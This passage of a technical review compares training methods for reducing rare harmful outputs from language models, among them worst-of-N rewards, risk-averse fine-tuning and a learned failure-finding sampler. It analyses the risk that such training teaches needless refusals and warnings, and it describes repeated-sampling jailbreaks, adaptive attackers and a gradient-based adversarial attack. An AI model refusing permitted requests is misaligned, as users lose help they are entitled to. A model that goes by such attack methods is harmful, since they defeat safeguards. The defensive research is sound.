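$$\Phi_t(u) = -e^{tu}, \qquad t < 0.$$

This curve also rises steeply at the bottom and flattens towards the top, and a more negative $t$ concentrates the rise further on the lowest ranks. It closely resembles the curve from the first iteration, because $(1-u)^7$ falls at about the same rate as $e^{-7u}$ near the bottom. With $t = -10$, about 99% of the total gain lies below the median, the same share as in the first iteration for N = 4.

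They compared these curves with two rewards that are optimal or nearly optimal for the ordinary win rate, the identity, $\Phi(u) = u$, and the logarithm, $\Phi(u) = \log u$. The logarithm corresponds to training a model to imitate its own best-of-N output. For each curve they varied $\beta$ and plotted the worst-of-N win rate against the KL divergence. The fixed point gave the best trade-off for both N = 2 and N = 4. The exponential was almost as good, with $t = -5$ for N = 2 and $t = -10$ for N = 4. The logarithm did worse, and the identity did worse still.

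The table below uses Theorem 3 to quantify these differences for N = 4. For each reward, $\beta$ is set so that the KL divergence is 0.19 nats, the same as for best-of-2 sampling.

| Reward | Single-draw win rate | Worst-of-4 win rate | Responses still in the base policy's worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, $u$ | 68% | 75% | 2.9% |
| Logarithm, $\log u$ | 67% | 80% | 1.0% |
| Exponential, $-e^{-10u}$ | 63% | 82% | 0.1% |
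| Fixed point for N = 4 | 64% | 82% | 0.4% |

The gain in the worst-of-4 win rate comes with a single-draw win rate four or five percentage points lower than the identity's. The logarithm does fairly well because it also falls steeply near rank zero, but it keeps rewarding improvements near the top, which use up divergence without helping much. The fixed point leaves more responses in the worst tenth than the exponential does and removes more from the ranks between about 0.25 and 0.5.

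The differences are much smaller for N = 2. At the same divergence, the identity wins about 72% of worst-of-2 comparisons, and the logarithm and the exponential with $t = -5$ both win about 73%. A special reward is therefore hardly worth using against an attacker who tries only twice. All these numbers assume perfect calibration and training, so experiments are needed to show how real models respond.

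### Attackers who adapt

Real attacks usually violate the assumption that all N responses come from one fixed prompt. The repeated-sampling attack tested in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) randomly shuffles characters and changes capitalization between attempts, and makes up to 7,200 attempts per request.

Random changes of this kind violate the assumption only mildly. If each variation is drawn independently, the responses are still independent draws from one distribution, the model's average behaviour over all the variations, so the formula for the lowest of N applies to that average. Training would also have to cover the variations, because good behaviour on the original wording may not carry over to a scrambled version.

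An attacker who learns from each refusal is a more serious problem. If the model fails on the plain request 0.1% of the time, an attacker needs 1,000 attempts for a 63% chance of success. If the attacker finds a wording on which the model fails 5% of the time, 20 attempts give about the same chance. Making the worst responses to the plain request rarer may not reduce failures on the other wording.

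InfAlign's fixed sampler is a reasonable model of someone who presses the regenerate button, but a poor model of a skilled attacker. Another approach is to train against an attacker that changes. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses a second language model as the attacker and trains the two together, so the defender faces new prompts as the attacker finds them. This is closer to how real attackers behave, but the defender's target depends on what the attacker has learned, so nobody can work it out in advance on a toy model. The defence is also only as broad as the attacks the second model discovers.

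### An unknown number of attempts

The reward also depends on N, which the attacker chooses. In the idealised setting, a wrong guess about N does little harm. At the divergence used in the table, the exponential reward with $t = -10$, which suits N = 4, wins more than 99% of worst-of-32 comparisons, compared with about 95% for the logarithm and about 79% for the identity. Balashankar and colleagues also found that their rewards transferred across N in real models, but they tested this only for best-of-N.

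These win rates can overstate safety because they compare the model with a base policy that faces the same number of attempts. An attacker cares about getting a usable answer, not about how it compares with the base policy's. With a bounded reward, training makes the worst responses rarer but never impossible. With N = 4 and $\beta = 1$, the first iteration's reward makes the very worst response about eight times rarer than under the base policy, so an attacker who can make eight times as many attempts is about as likely to get it as before training.

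Designing for a much larger N, such as 100, makes the reward depend almost entirely on telling apart responses that a developer will rarely see during calibration. At N = 100, half of the first iteration's total gain lies in the lowest 0.35% of ranks.

### Mistakes at the bottom of the ranking

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that in ordinary training, a reward model's errors among high-scoring responses do the most damage, and that ranking those responses correctly is enough to guide training. In worst-of-N training, errors among low-scoring responses matter more. The reward is nearly flat at the top, so misranking good responses hardly matters, but it is steep at the bottom, where confusing a dangerous response with a merely clumsy one changes the reward a good deal. A reward model that works well in ordinary training may therefore be a poor choice for worst-of-N training.

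Calibration adds its own error. Balashankar and colleagues bound the largest error in the estimated rank, and with K = 100 the bound is about 0.14 at 95% confidence. The typical error near rank zero is much smaller, about 0.01 for a response whose true rank is 0.01. Resolution is the harder limit, because any response that scores below all 100 samples gets a calibrated reward of zero, whether it belongs to the worst 1% or the worst millionth.

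Even perfectly calibrated ranks don't reflect how much worse one response is than another. Suppose one response in 10,000 gives working instructions for a weapon, while the rest of the worst 1% are merely rude. Under $-e^{-10u}$, the weapon instructions get a reward of about −1.00, and a rude reply at rank 0.01 gets about −0.90. That difference is only a tenth of the whole scale, even though the weapon instructions are far more harmful.

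Using raw scores would let the severity of a bad response count. Takakura and colleagues' method allows this because it recalculates the reward at each training step from the scores of a small group of responses, eight in their experiments. They point out that InfAlign-CTRL works only with a single reward, a win-rate objective and selection rules of the best-of-N type, and that their method removes all three restrictions. But a group of eight will seldom contain a one-in-10,000 response. Raw scores also bring back the problem that calibration was meant to solve, since the size of a preference model's score may not mean much.

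### The cost of refusing too much

A model can nearly always avoid a harmful answer by refusing. The worst-of-N objective contains no term for helpfulness, so only the KL penalty discourages needless refusals. That penalty discourages every change from the base policy, whether the change makes the model more or less helpful.

The shape of the reward gives some protection against needless refusals. If a refusal is at rank 0.95 for harmlessness and a safe, useful answer is at 0.6, the identity reward favours the refusal by 0.35. In the first iteration for N = 4, the refusal's advantage is less than 0.004. Once a reply is safe enough to be in the upper half, a more cautious one earns almost no extra reward.

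Calibrating each prompt separately gives the lowest-ranked answer to a request for a cake recipe the same reward as the lowest-ranked answer to a request for a bomb recipe, even though every answer about the cake may be harmless. Training then pushes the model away from half of its harmless cake answers because of small differences in a harmlessness score. If the reward model scores refusals or warnings slightly higher, the model will learn to refuse or add warnings unnecessarily.

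Other safety training deals with this by treating harmless prompts differently. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) trains the model to refuse harmful requests and adds a KL term that keeps its answers to benign ones close to the original model's. A developer could combine such a term with the worst-of-N reward by applying that reward only to prompts where a bad answer could do real harm. Somebody would have to identify those prompts, and attackers would try to disguise dangerous requests as harmless ones.

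## Experiments that train models to improve their worst responses

Balashankar and colleagues tested their worst-of-N reward on one practical task, making a chat assistant less harmful. They trained the reward model on about 42,000 harmlessness comparisons in a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. The reward model and the base policy were both versions of PaLM-2 S, a Google language model from 2023. The team first fine-tuned the base policy on preferred replies.

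They calibrated the reward with 100 base-policy replies per training prompt and applied the exponential curve $-e^{tu}$. They then trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. Repeating the training with KL penalties from 0.01 to 0.09 gave each method a curve of win rate against KL divergence, which let them compare methods at equal divergence.

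The judge was a larger model, PaLM-2 M. It agreed with the human label on 77.0% of harmlessness comparisons, and Balashankar and colleagues point out that human raters often agree with one another less than that. But the judge learned from the same preference data as the reward model. If both models learned the same mistake from that data, a policy that exploits it would score well with both.

They compared the result with ordinary RLHF with an uncalibrated reward; IPO, which optimises the standard win rate; and BonBon and BOND, which train a model to imitate its own best-of-N output. The exponential reward's worst-of-4 win rate was up to 5% higher than that of the best competing method, and $t = -10$ worked best, as the toy model had predicted. They also report an improvement for N = 32, which they plot without stating its size.

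A gap of 5% is larger than the theory suggests. In the idealised setting with N = 4, the exponential reward beats the logarithm, the target behind BonBon and BOND, by only about two percentage points. Calibration probably explains part of the gain, since calibrated rewards with no further transformation also improved the standard win rate on this task. The gap between the curves is also reported as "up to" 5%, so the typical gap is smaller.

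The experiment measured a win rate on held-out prompts from the same dataset. It did not measure how often the trained model gives harmful answers, and a model can beat the base policy while still giving many of them. It also did not test whether the trained model would comply if requests were reworded or sampled repeatedly. The harmlessness results do not include a helpfulness score, so the model may have won partly by refusing more often.

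Balashankar and colleagues separately tested the reward model by adding "Sorry, I can't help you with that" to the start of the preferred replies in the harmlessness training data, and "Sure" to the start of those in the helpfulness data. A reward model trained on this data could learn to reward the phrases themselves. In the test data, they added these phrases to the worse replies instead, and calibrated reward models stayed more accurate than uncalibrated ones. This robustness could help prevent needless refusals.

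Calibration alone doesn't easily explain this result. Exact calibration keeps the order of any two replies to the same prompt, so it can't correct a comparison that the reward model gets wrong. Calibrating with only 100 samples can turn close comparisons into ties, and the two reward models may have differed in how they were trained. The test covers only the reward model, so it doesn't show that a policy trained with a calibrated reward refuses less.

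### Failures too rare to learn from

InfAlign's training and ordinary RLHF both learn from replies that the current policy produces. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that such training directly lowers the probability of a bad reply only when that reply is sampled. Otherwise the probability falls only indirectly, because the model generalises from similar replies or because other replies become more likely.

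A set of N samples usually contains no examples of a failure that occurs less often than about once in N replies. If a model fails once in 10,000 replies, a training batch of 512 contains a failure only about 5% of the time. A steeper penalty, such as the exponential reward, increases the weight of each sampled failure but has no effect on unsampled ones.

The problem grows as training succeeds. Suppose that a reply either passes or fails, with failure probability $p$, and that training adjusts the log-odds of failure. The average update to the log-odds is proportional to $p(1-p)$, and a given change in the log-odds changes $p$ in proportion to $p(1-p)$ as well. The failure rate therefore follows

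$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -c\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $t$ counts updates and $c$ depends on the learning rate and on how much worse a failure scores. Once $p$ is small, it falls roughly as $1/(ct)$. Cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% then takes about ten times as many updates in total, and reaching 0.01% takes ten times as many again. Real models have many kinds of failure and can generalise between them, so they may do better than this.

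### Training on the worst of a batch

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) trained models on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average score over the worst fraction of cases. Their method generates a batch of responses to different prompts, scores them, and updates the policy using only the lowest-scoring ones. With a batch of 100 and a risk level of 40%, it would use the 40 worst responses.

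A policy trained only on bad responses has few examples of what it should do instead. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore started from a model they had already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text. They trained on whole batches at first, then gradually dropped the better responses. In the settings they report for film reviews, the batch reached its smallest size after 95% of training.

They tested the method on three tasks in which a model continues a piece of text. In the first, the model should continue the opening of an IMDB film review in a positive tone. In the other two, it should continue comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset without toxic language. The table gives average scores on the hardest test prompts for GPT-2, a small language model with 117 million parameters. Higher is better in every row, and the figures after ± are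 standard deviations over three training runs.

| Task | Untrained GPT-2 | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, sentiment | −2.61 | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| Wikipedia comments, non-toxicity | 0.35 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, non-toxicity | 1.66 | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

The two toxicity results are fairly clear. The gain on film reviews is larger but less certain, because results varied widely between training runs. In a single run with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the score on the hardest film reviews also improved, from −1.51 with ordinary RLHF to −1.11.

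Fluency fell only slightly by Chaudhary and colleagues' measure. Perplexity, which rises as a model assigns a lower probability to a fixed piece of good text, went from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2 on film reviews and from 22.1 to 23.0 for GPT-J. The variety of words and phrases hardly changed. Fluency fell further with more risk aversion. Lowering the risk level from 40% to 20% raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6, while the average sentiment score rose from 1.57 to 1.76. They also found that their model scored better than ordinary RLHF across the whole range of prompts, from easy to hard.

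A higher score doesn't always mean a better response. In one prompt, a reviewer calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and the text breaks off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved". The sentiment score rose from about −3.0 for the prompt to 0.7 for the continuation, but the review contradicts itself. Measuring perplexity on other text cannot reveal this kind of damage.

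The bad cases here also differ from those in worst-of-N sampling, because each batch mixes many prompts and its lowest-scoring responses come mainly from the hard ones. The method therefore improves the average response to hard prompts more than the rare bad response to an easy one. It also doesn't solve the problem of rare failures, because the worst 40% of a batch contains no failures if the batch itself contains none.

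### Playing against the responses that are hardest to beat

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, add risk aversion to methods that treat alignment as a game between two policies, each trained to produce the reply that a preference model favours. In practice, one model can play both sides. Earlier versions value a reply by its average chance of beating the opponent's replies. Horwitz and colleagues give more weight to the opponent's replies that are hardest to beat.

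Suppose one reply beats four opposing replies with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and a second reply beats each of them with probability 0.65. The first has the higher average, 0.70 against 0.65. CVaR at 25% scores each reply only against its hardest opponent, so the second reply scores higher, 0.65 against 0.10. Horwitz and colleagues tested CVaR and entropic risk, a smoother measure that includes every opposing reply but gives exponentially more weight to the worst outcomes.

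One experiment trained policies on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels which reply people preferred and how harmful each reply is. A reply won only if a language model judge preferred it to the opponent's reply and a separate cost model scored it as less harmful. The opponents were five versions of the starting model that sampled with different amounts of randomness, plus three models from other families.

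The next table shows this combined win rate, averaged over the worst 12.5% of prompts, for four groups of prompts. "Conflict" prompts are those where the preferred reply and the safer reply differ. The baseline shown is the best of those tested and uses the same training without risk aversion.

| Training | Random | Conflict | Severe harm | Mild harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk aversion | 27.1% | 33.8% | 57.2% | 50.8% |
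| Entropic risk, level 10 | 37.1% | 40.3% | 60.9% | 53.6% |
| CVaR at 25% | 36.8% | 37.2% | 56.5% | 49.4% |
| CVaR at 12.5% | 30.8% | 34.2% | 56.8% | 48.6% |

Training on entropic risk improved results in all four groups of prompts. CVaR helped on random and conflict prompts but did slightly worse than the baseline on both groups of harmful prompts, where safety matters most. The policy trained on CVaR at 12.5% did not score best even on that measure. The results are averages over 100 samples, so the worst 12.5% is only about a dozen samples. On random prompts, the reported uncertainty is also large, at ±12.3 points for the baseline and ±9.5 for entropic risk. The gains in every group are encouraging evidence for entropic risk, but their exact sizes aren't reliable.

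Horwitz and colleagues report no statistically significant drop in how often the judge preferred the trained model's replies. Safety win rates rose by one to three points over the risk-neutral baseline. Variance across samples was also three to five times lower for the risk-averse policies than for the starting model. Lower variance should help against repeated sampling, but only if the typical reply is safe. The researchers did not test this by drawing many replies and keeping the worst.

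A second problem for this method is that risk estimates based on a few opposing replies are usually biased. Horwitz and colleagues track the bias during training and subtract it without drawing more samples. In a simulated game with 15 samples per update, this reduced the final error about fiftyfold. The correction can't provide information about failures that don't appear in any of the sampled replies.

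### A second model that looks for failures

Zhao and colleagues address rare failures by changing where the samples come from. Their method, called RePULSe, trains a second language model to produce low-scoring replies, and then lowers the probability that the main policy gives them. The second model, or sampler, aims at the distribution

$$\sigma(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\,e^{-\gamma r(x,y)}.$$

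Like worst-of-N sampling, this target multiplies a reply's probability by a factor that grows as its reward falls. The constant $\gamma$ controls how quickly this factor grows. Suppose that failures make up one reply in 10,000 and score ten points below everything else. With $\gamma = 1$, each failure's weight rises about 22,000-fold relative to other replies, so failures make up about 69% of the target. The term $\pi(y \mid x)$ keeps the search on replies the policy might give, and it makes the target change as the policy learns.

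The sampler only approximates this target, so RePULSe weights each sampled reply by the ratio between its probability under the target and its probability under the sampler. The training step then combines two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)\big] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\sigma}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first part is ordinary reinforcement learning. It makes replies more likely if they score above a baseline $b$, such as the average score, and less likely if they score below it. The second part lowers the probability of the replies the sampler finds, with strength $\alpha$.

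In the pass/fail calculation above, the second part lowers the log-odds of failure at a steady rate as long as failures make up most of the target. During this period, the failure rate shrinks by a constant factor per update, far faster than $1/(ct)$. Progress slows again once failures are rare even in the target, but this happens at a much lower failure rate.

The sampler has to find many kinds of failure. If it produced only one insult, training would remove that insult and leave the others. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained it with an objective that heavily penalises it for missing any part of the target. They also ran a version in which the policy supplied the samples for both parts, to check that the sampler itself makes the difference. They note that Chaudhary and colleagues' method resembles this simpler version.

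A small demonstration compared RePULSe with other training methods, including ordinary reinforcement learning. Each method trained DistilGPT2, a compact version of GPT-2, to continue the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens (words or word fragments). There were few enough possible outputs to calculate the exact probability that the model would produce any word from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly but then made little further progress, while RePULSe kept reducing it throughout training and reached a much lower value. The average reward was nearly the same for all methods.

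Two more realistic experiments used chat models, one with 135 million parameters and replies of up to 20 tokens, the other with 1 billion parameters and replies of up to 100 tokens. The 20,000 training prompts included both ordinary requests and attempts to get harmful answers. Zhao and colleagues counted a reply as bad if its reward fell below a threshold, which they chose by reading examples so that most replies below it were plainly unacceptable. For each method, they compared the share of bad replies with the average return, which is the reward minus the KL penalty.

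With the larger model, RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between average reward and the probability of bad replies than the alternatives did. With the smaller model, it did better only when bad replies were already rare, which is where the theory predicts that ordinary training sees too few of them. One alternative was reinforcement learning with an extra penalty on low scores, which is similar in purpose to InfAlign's exponential reward, so a steeper reward was not enough to match the learned sampler in these cases.

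Zhao and colleagues also attacked the trained models with greedy coordinate gradient, which uses a model's internals to find a string of tokens that makes it misbehave. They added an optimised string to each of ten prompts and drew 1,000 replies per prompt. An attack succeeded if at least one reply fell below the threshold, so the test amounts to worst-of-1,000 sampling on an adversarial prompt. RePULSe reduced the success rate compared with the alternatives. This is weak evidence about attacks in general, because with only ten prompts, one more success changes a model's rate by ten percentage points.

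### What the sampler costs

RePULSe needs a set of replies from the policy and another from the sampler at every step, which roughly doubles the computation. Zhao and colleagues accounted for this by giving every method the same total number of samples. RePULSe therefore made half as many policy updates as the other methods but still outperformed them.

The high KL penalties in that comparison favoured RePULSe. With penalties that high, the policies had nearly finished learning, so the competing methods gained little from their extra updates. With lower penalties, policies take longer to train, and RePULSe fell far behind methods that made twice as many updates. A developer whose model is still improving rapidly with ordinary training would probably do better to continue with it and add the sampler later.

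The sampler also has to find failures before it can learn to produce them. If the starting model fails once in a million replies, the sampler may find none and learn nothing useful. Zhao and colleagues expect failures to be harder to find in well-trained models, and leave better search methods to future work. Their experiments don't show whether the method would work on a model that is already quite safe, which is the case that matters most to a large developer.

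The sampler is also a security risk, because it is trained to give bad answers and anyone who stole one built from a capable model could misuse it. Zhao and colleagues note that the sampler becomes less harmful as the policy improves, and that someone could build a similar model through ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward reversed. A developer would still have to guard the sampler or delete it after training.

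### Helpfulness and refusals

The four methods define the worst cases differently, which makes their results hard to compare directly.

| Method | Worst cases during training | Main measurement | Effect on ordinary quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential reward | Low-ranked replies to each prompt | Worst-of-N win rate | No helpfulness score for the harmlessness model |
| Risk-averse fine-tuning | Lowest-scoring responses in a batch of prompts | Average score on the hardest prompts | Slightly higher perplexity, similar variety |
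| Risk-sensitive games | Opposing replies that are hardest to beat | Combined win rate on the worst prompts | No significant drop in preference win rate |
| Learned sampler | Low-scoring replies found by a second model | Share of replies below a threshold | Better trade-off with average return |

None of the four papers includes a refusal rate among its main results, so the risk of excessive refusal has to be estimated from other measurements. The risk is greatest for the exponential reward, because that experiment used a reward model trained only on harmlessness. The combined win rate in Horwitz and colleagues' study gives some protection against excessive refusal, since a refusal counts as a win only if the judge also prefers it. But the judge may well prefer a refusal on the most harmful prompts, and readers can't tell from those prompts whether the model also refuses harmless requests.

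Zhao and colleagues included many ordinary prompts and scored the responses with general reward models, so the policy's average return would probably have fallen if it had started to refuse ordinary questions. Chaudhary and colleagues' tasks can't show whether a model has started to do this, because a model that continues a film review has no request to refuse. They acknowledge that they did not test question answering.

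The measurements also differ in how independent they are of the training. Balashankar and colleagues used a separate judge, while Zhao and colleagues counted bad replies with the same reward model they used to train the policy. Some of the improvement in the second case could therefore come from harmful replies that the reward model does not detect.

### From small experiments to deployed models

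These controlled experiments are good evidence about training methods because when two policies start from the same model and use the same prompts and number of samples, a consistent difference between them probably comes from the method. The results suggest that paying extra attention to bad outcomes can improve them with little reduction in the average, at least in small models. The learned sampler's result is the most relevant to rare failures, because the sampler was the only one of the four designed to find them.

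Whether the gains carry over to today's leading models is much less certain. Zhao and colleagues and Chaudhary and colleagues trained models that had at most 6 billion parameters and gave short answers. A larger model may generalise better from the failures it sees, which would make a sampler less necessary. Its failures may also be rarer and more varied, which would make a sampler harder to train. These experiments tested neither possibility.

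The experiments also give little evidence about attackers who adapt. Only Zhao and colleagues ran an attack that searched for a better prompt, and they ran it after training.

The evaluations are also too small to establish that a rare failure is gone. Zhao and colleagues tested their larger model on 2,500 prompts with four replies each. Even if none of those 10,000 replies had been bad, the true failure rate could still have been as high as about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. A service that gives a million replies a day would produce about 300 bad ones at that rate.

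## Experiments that use the lowest-scoring response as a negative example

The lowest of N responses can also serve as training material, as an example of what the model should not write. Many developers replace the reinforcement learning step of RLHF with training on pairs of responses, often through direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each pair has a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ to the same prompt, and training minimises

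$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The expression in square brackets measures how much training has raised the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, and the loss falls as this value increases. In safety training, the rejected response can be a harmful answer and the chosen one a refusal, as *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes.

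Human preference labels are expensive, so developers often build preference pairs automatically. They sample N responses to each prompt, score them with a reward model, and label the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. Five samples per prompt is common. *BEACON* (2025), which proposes a rule for when to stop sampling, uses 16 for its standard comparison.

In the paracetamol example, the pair would consist of the full warning, which scored 0.91, and the advice to take more tablets, which scored 0.12. The three replies in between would go unused. The scores only determine which replies form the pair and don't appear in the loss, which starts at log 2, or 0.69, for every pair.

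Suppose training doubles the probability of the warning and makes the bad advice 100 times less likely. The ratio between the two rises 200-fold, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.46. The loss would fall to the same value if the warning became half as likely and the bad advice 400 times less likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can lower both probabilities in this way, and that the rejected response has a disproportionate effect on the loss. The choice of rejected response could therefore matter a good deal.

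### Early uses of the best and worst of N

BoNBoN, the method that Gui and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a model so that a single draw imitates best-of-n. Fine-tuning on the best samples alone has the right target in theory but barely improved the model in practice. BoNBoN therefore adds a term that contrasts the best sample, $y_{(n)}$, with the worst, $y_{(1)}$:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(y_{(n)})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_{(n)})}{\pi(y_{(1)})}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{(n)})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{(1)})}-g_n\right)^2\right].$$

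The constant $g_n = (n-1)\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac{1}{n-1}\right)$ is the average gap that an exact best-of-n policy would produce, and is about 18 for n = 8. The formula follows because best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at rank $u$ by $nu^{n-1}$. The squared term penalises gaps that are too wide or too narrow, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The first term keeps the probability of the best sample high, which prevents the model from lowering the probabilities of both the best and worst samples.

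Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN on Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, with eight samples per prompt from dialogue and summarisation datasets. In dialogue, BoNBoN reached win rates of around 85% against the base model, close to the 89% that exact best-of-8 would achieve. DPO and a related method, IPO, needed much longer responses to win as often, in some cases nearly twice the original length. When asked for a list of dirty words, the BoNBoN model declined in one short sentence, while the IPO model wrote a paragraph of apology. The same reward model ranked the training samples and determined the wins, so the win rates are better evidence that BoNBoN imitates best-of-8 sampling than that people prefer its responses.

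*West-of-N* used the same kind of pair to train reward models. The method first trains a preference model on existing labels, then uses it in a tournament among 64 responses to each new prompt to find the best and worst. It then trains a new reward model on these pairs and the original data. The new pairs raised accuracy on held-out human labels by up to about 2.3%, compared with roughly 1% from doubling the human data.

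The gains grew with N. With N = 2, the extra pairs made the reward model worse, because the preference model labeled every pair, including close ones that it often got wrong. With larger N, the two responses in each pair differed more, and the labels matched GPT-4's judgments more often.

### When N grows to hundreds

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger N also helps when the pairs train the language model itself. They used two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, sampled 5 to 200 responses per prompt, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares the trained model's answers to 805 questions with those of a reference model. The scores below are length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's bias toward long answers.

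More samples did not reliably help any of the four models. The base Llama fluctuated, and the instruction-tuned Mistral improved slightly before declining. The instruction-tuned Llama declined most clearly, scoring 45.2% with 5 samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400, even though the training loss fell as the number of samples rose.

Raising N changes both responses in the pair, so Xiao and colleagues next varied them separately. For each prompt, they computed the mean and standard deviation of the scores and selected the responses closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Adding the highest- and lowest-scoring responses gave seven positions and 21 possible pairs. They trained 84 models, one for each combination of pair and starting model. The next table shows results from a later run with 400 samples per prompt on the instruction-tuned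 Llama, which scored 23.8% before training.

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: two standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| One standard deviation below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| One standard deviation above | 42.3% | 35.2% |

When the highest-scoring response is the chosen one, using a rejected response that scores two standard deviations below the mean, instead of the lowest-scoring one, adds seven points. If scores follow a normal distribution, this rejected response is still about the ninth lowest of 400.

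The table supports a weaker claim than that of Xiao and colleagues, who call this position crucial. When the chosen response has the highest score, rejecting an average response does nearly as well. Small differences between the middle rows mean little, because the sampling error on 805 questions can be almost two points and the table includes no repeated training runs. The large drops come from rejecting the lowest-scoring response or one that scores too high.

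Xiao and colleagues' practical recipe uses the best of all N samples as the chosen response and the worst of a random five as the rejected one. Scores rose for all four models as N went from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop at the end for the instruction-tuned Llama. On that Llama model, they got 49.1% with 400 samples and a less extreme rejected response, compared with 45.2% for their own version of DPO with ordinary best-and-worst pairs from five samples. The gain is smaller when measured against the 48.2% that Meng, Xia and Chen reported for the same baseline in *SimPO* (2024).

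### Related results from 2025 and 2026

A limited literature search found no independent replication of the 21-pair comparison. Work on reward models gives a partly contrary result. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse what a reward model learns when the best and worst responses come from separate sets of N. With no ties, their result for a response at rank $u$ becomes

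$$(N-1)\log\frac{u}{1-u},$$

plus a constant for each prompt. This reward ranks responses correctly, and its differences grow with N. Between the median and rank 0.9 the difference is 2.2 for N = 2 and 15.4 for N = 8, so a larger N leaves more room for estimation error before two responses swap places. The drawback is that a larger N concentrates the training pairs at the two extremes, and the model sees few comparisons between middling responses.

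In simulations with the rejected response drawn independently, larger N helped when there were few pairs, but N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10% with about 131,000 pairs. On real prompts with responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Pukdee and colleagues found that best-and-worst pairs with larger N gave better reward models when there were few pairs and equally good ones when there were many.

This doesn't directly contradict the DPO results. A clear example of a bad response helps a reward model, which only has to rank the responses it is given, but it offers little guidance to a language model, which has to learn what to write. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) makes a related point about chosen responses: if high-reward responses are missing from the training pairs, DPO has no direct signal to make them more likely.

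There is also a theoretical reason to avoid extreme rejected responses. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) derives the ideal distribution of rejected responses for a given target policy, assuming that the chosen responses come from the base policy. If a response is $k$ times rarer under the target policy than under the base policy, the ideal distribution multiplies its base probability by $k^{\beta}$ and then normalizes. With $\beta = 0.01$, the value in the Llama experiments above, a response that is 1,000 times rarer under the target policy gets only 7% more weight than under the base policy, so the ideal rejected response is close to an ordinary draw. Actual pairs break the theorem's assumption because they use the best of N as the chosen response, but the result is consistent with the good scores for average rejected responses.

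### Why the minimum may be a poor example

The lowest-scoring of several hundred replies may be malformed, for example by repeating one sentence, breaking off halfway or switching language. The model can quickly learn to tell such a reply from a good one, and DPO gives a pair less weight as the gap between its two probabilities widens, so the pair soon contributes little to training. Training on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses gave the lowest training loss but worse results on AlpacaEval 2 than training on pairs with less extreme rejected responses, which fits this explanation. In *West-of-N*, removing some of the pairs whose responses were least likely under the model further improved the reward models, which offers some indirect support.

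Xiao and colleagues also give a formal argument, which is less convincing. They show that the difference between the highest and lowest reward scores grows with N, and conclude that the DPO loss saturates. But the loss depends on the policy's probabilities, not the reward model's scores, so a wide score gap doesn't saturate it at the start of training. The argument works only if training separates pairs with wide score gaps faster than other pairs.

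Another possibility is that the reward model has scored the reply too low. Taking the minimum of many scores favours replies with large downward errors, the reverse of ordinary reward hacking. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. A reply that scores three points below average is then expected to be only 1.5 points below average in quality. It is still expected to be worse than a reply with a higher score, so noise of this kind doesn't make the lowest-scoring reply a worse negative example. For that to happen, the reward model would have to make unusually large errors on the lowest-scoring replies, for example by giving a very low score to a correct answer in an unfamiliar format.

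*West-of-N* offers some evidence against this. Its labels became more accurate up to N = 64, whereas the instruction-tuned Llama was already doing worse at 60 samples. The two studies used different models and scorers, so the comparison is only suggestive. *West-of-N* also proves that, with unlimited samples, the label on a best-and-worst pair is correct with probability at least $1-2\varepsilon$. But the proof assumes that the preference model's error is at most $\varepsilon$ on every pair, which rules out large errors at the extremes.

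My own guess would favour easy pairs over misjudged ones, but nobody has settled the question by checking the rejected replies.

### Rare failures in safety training

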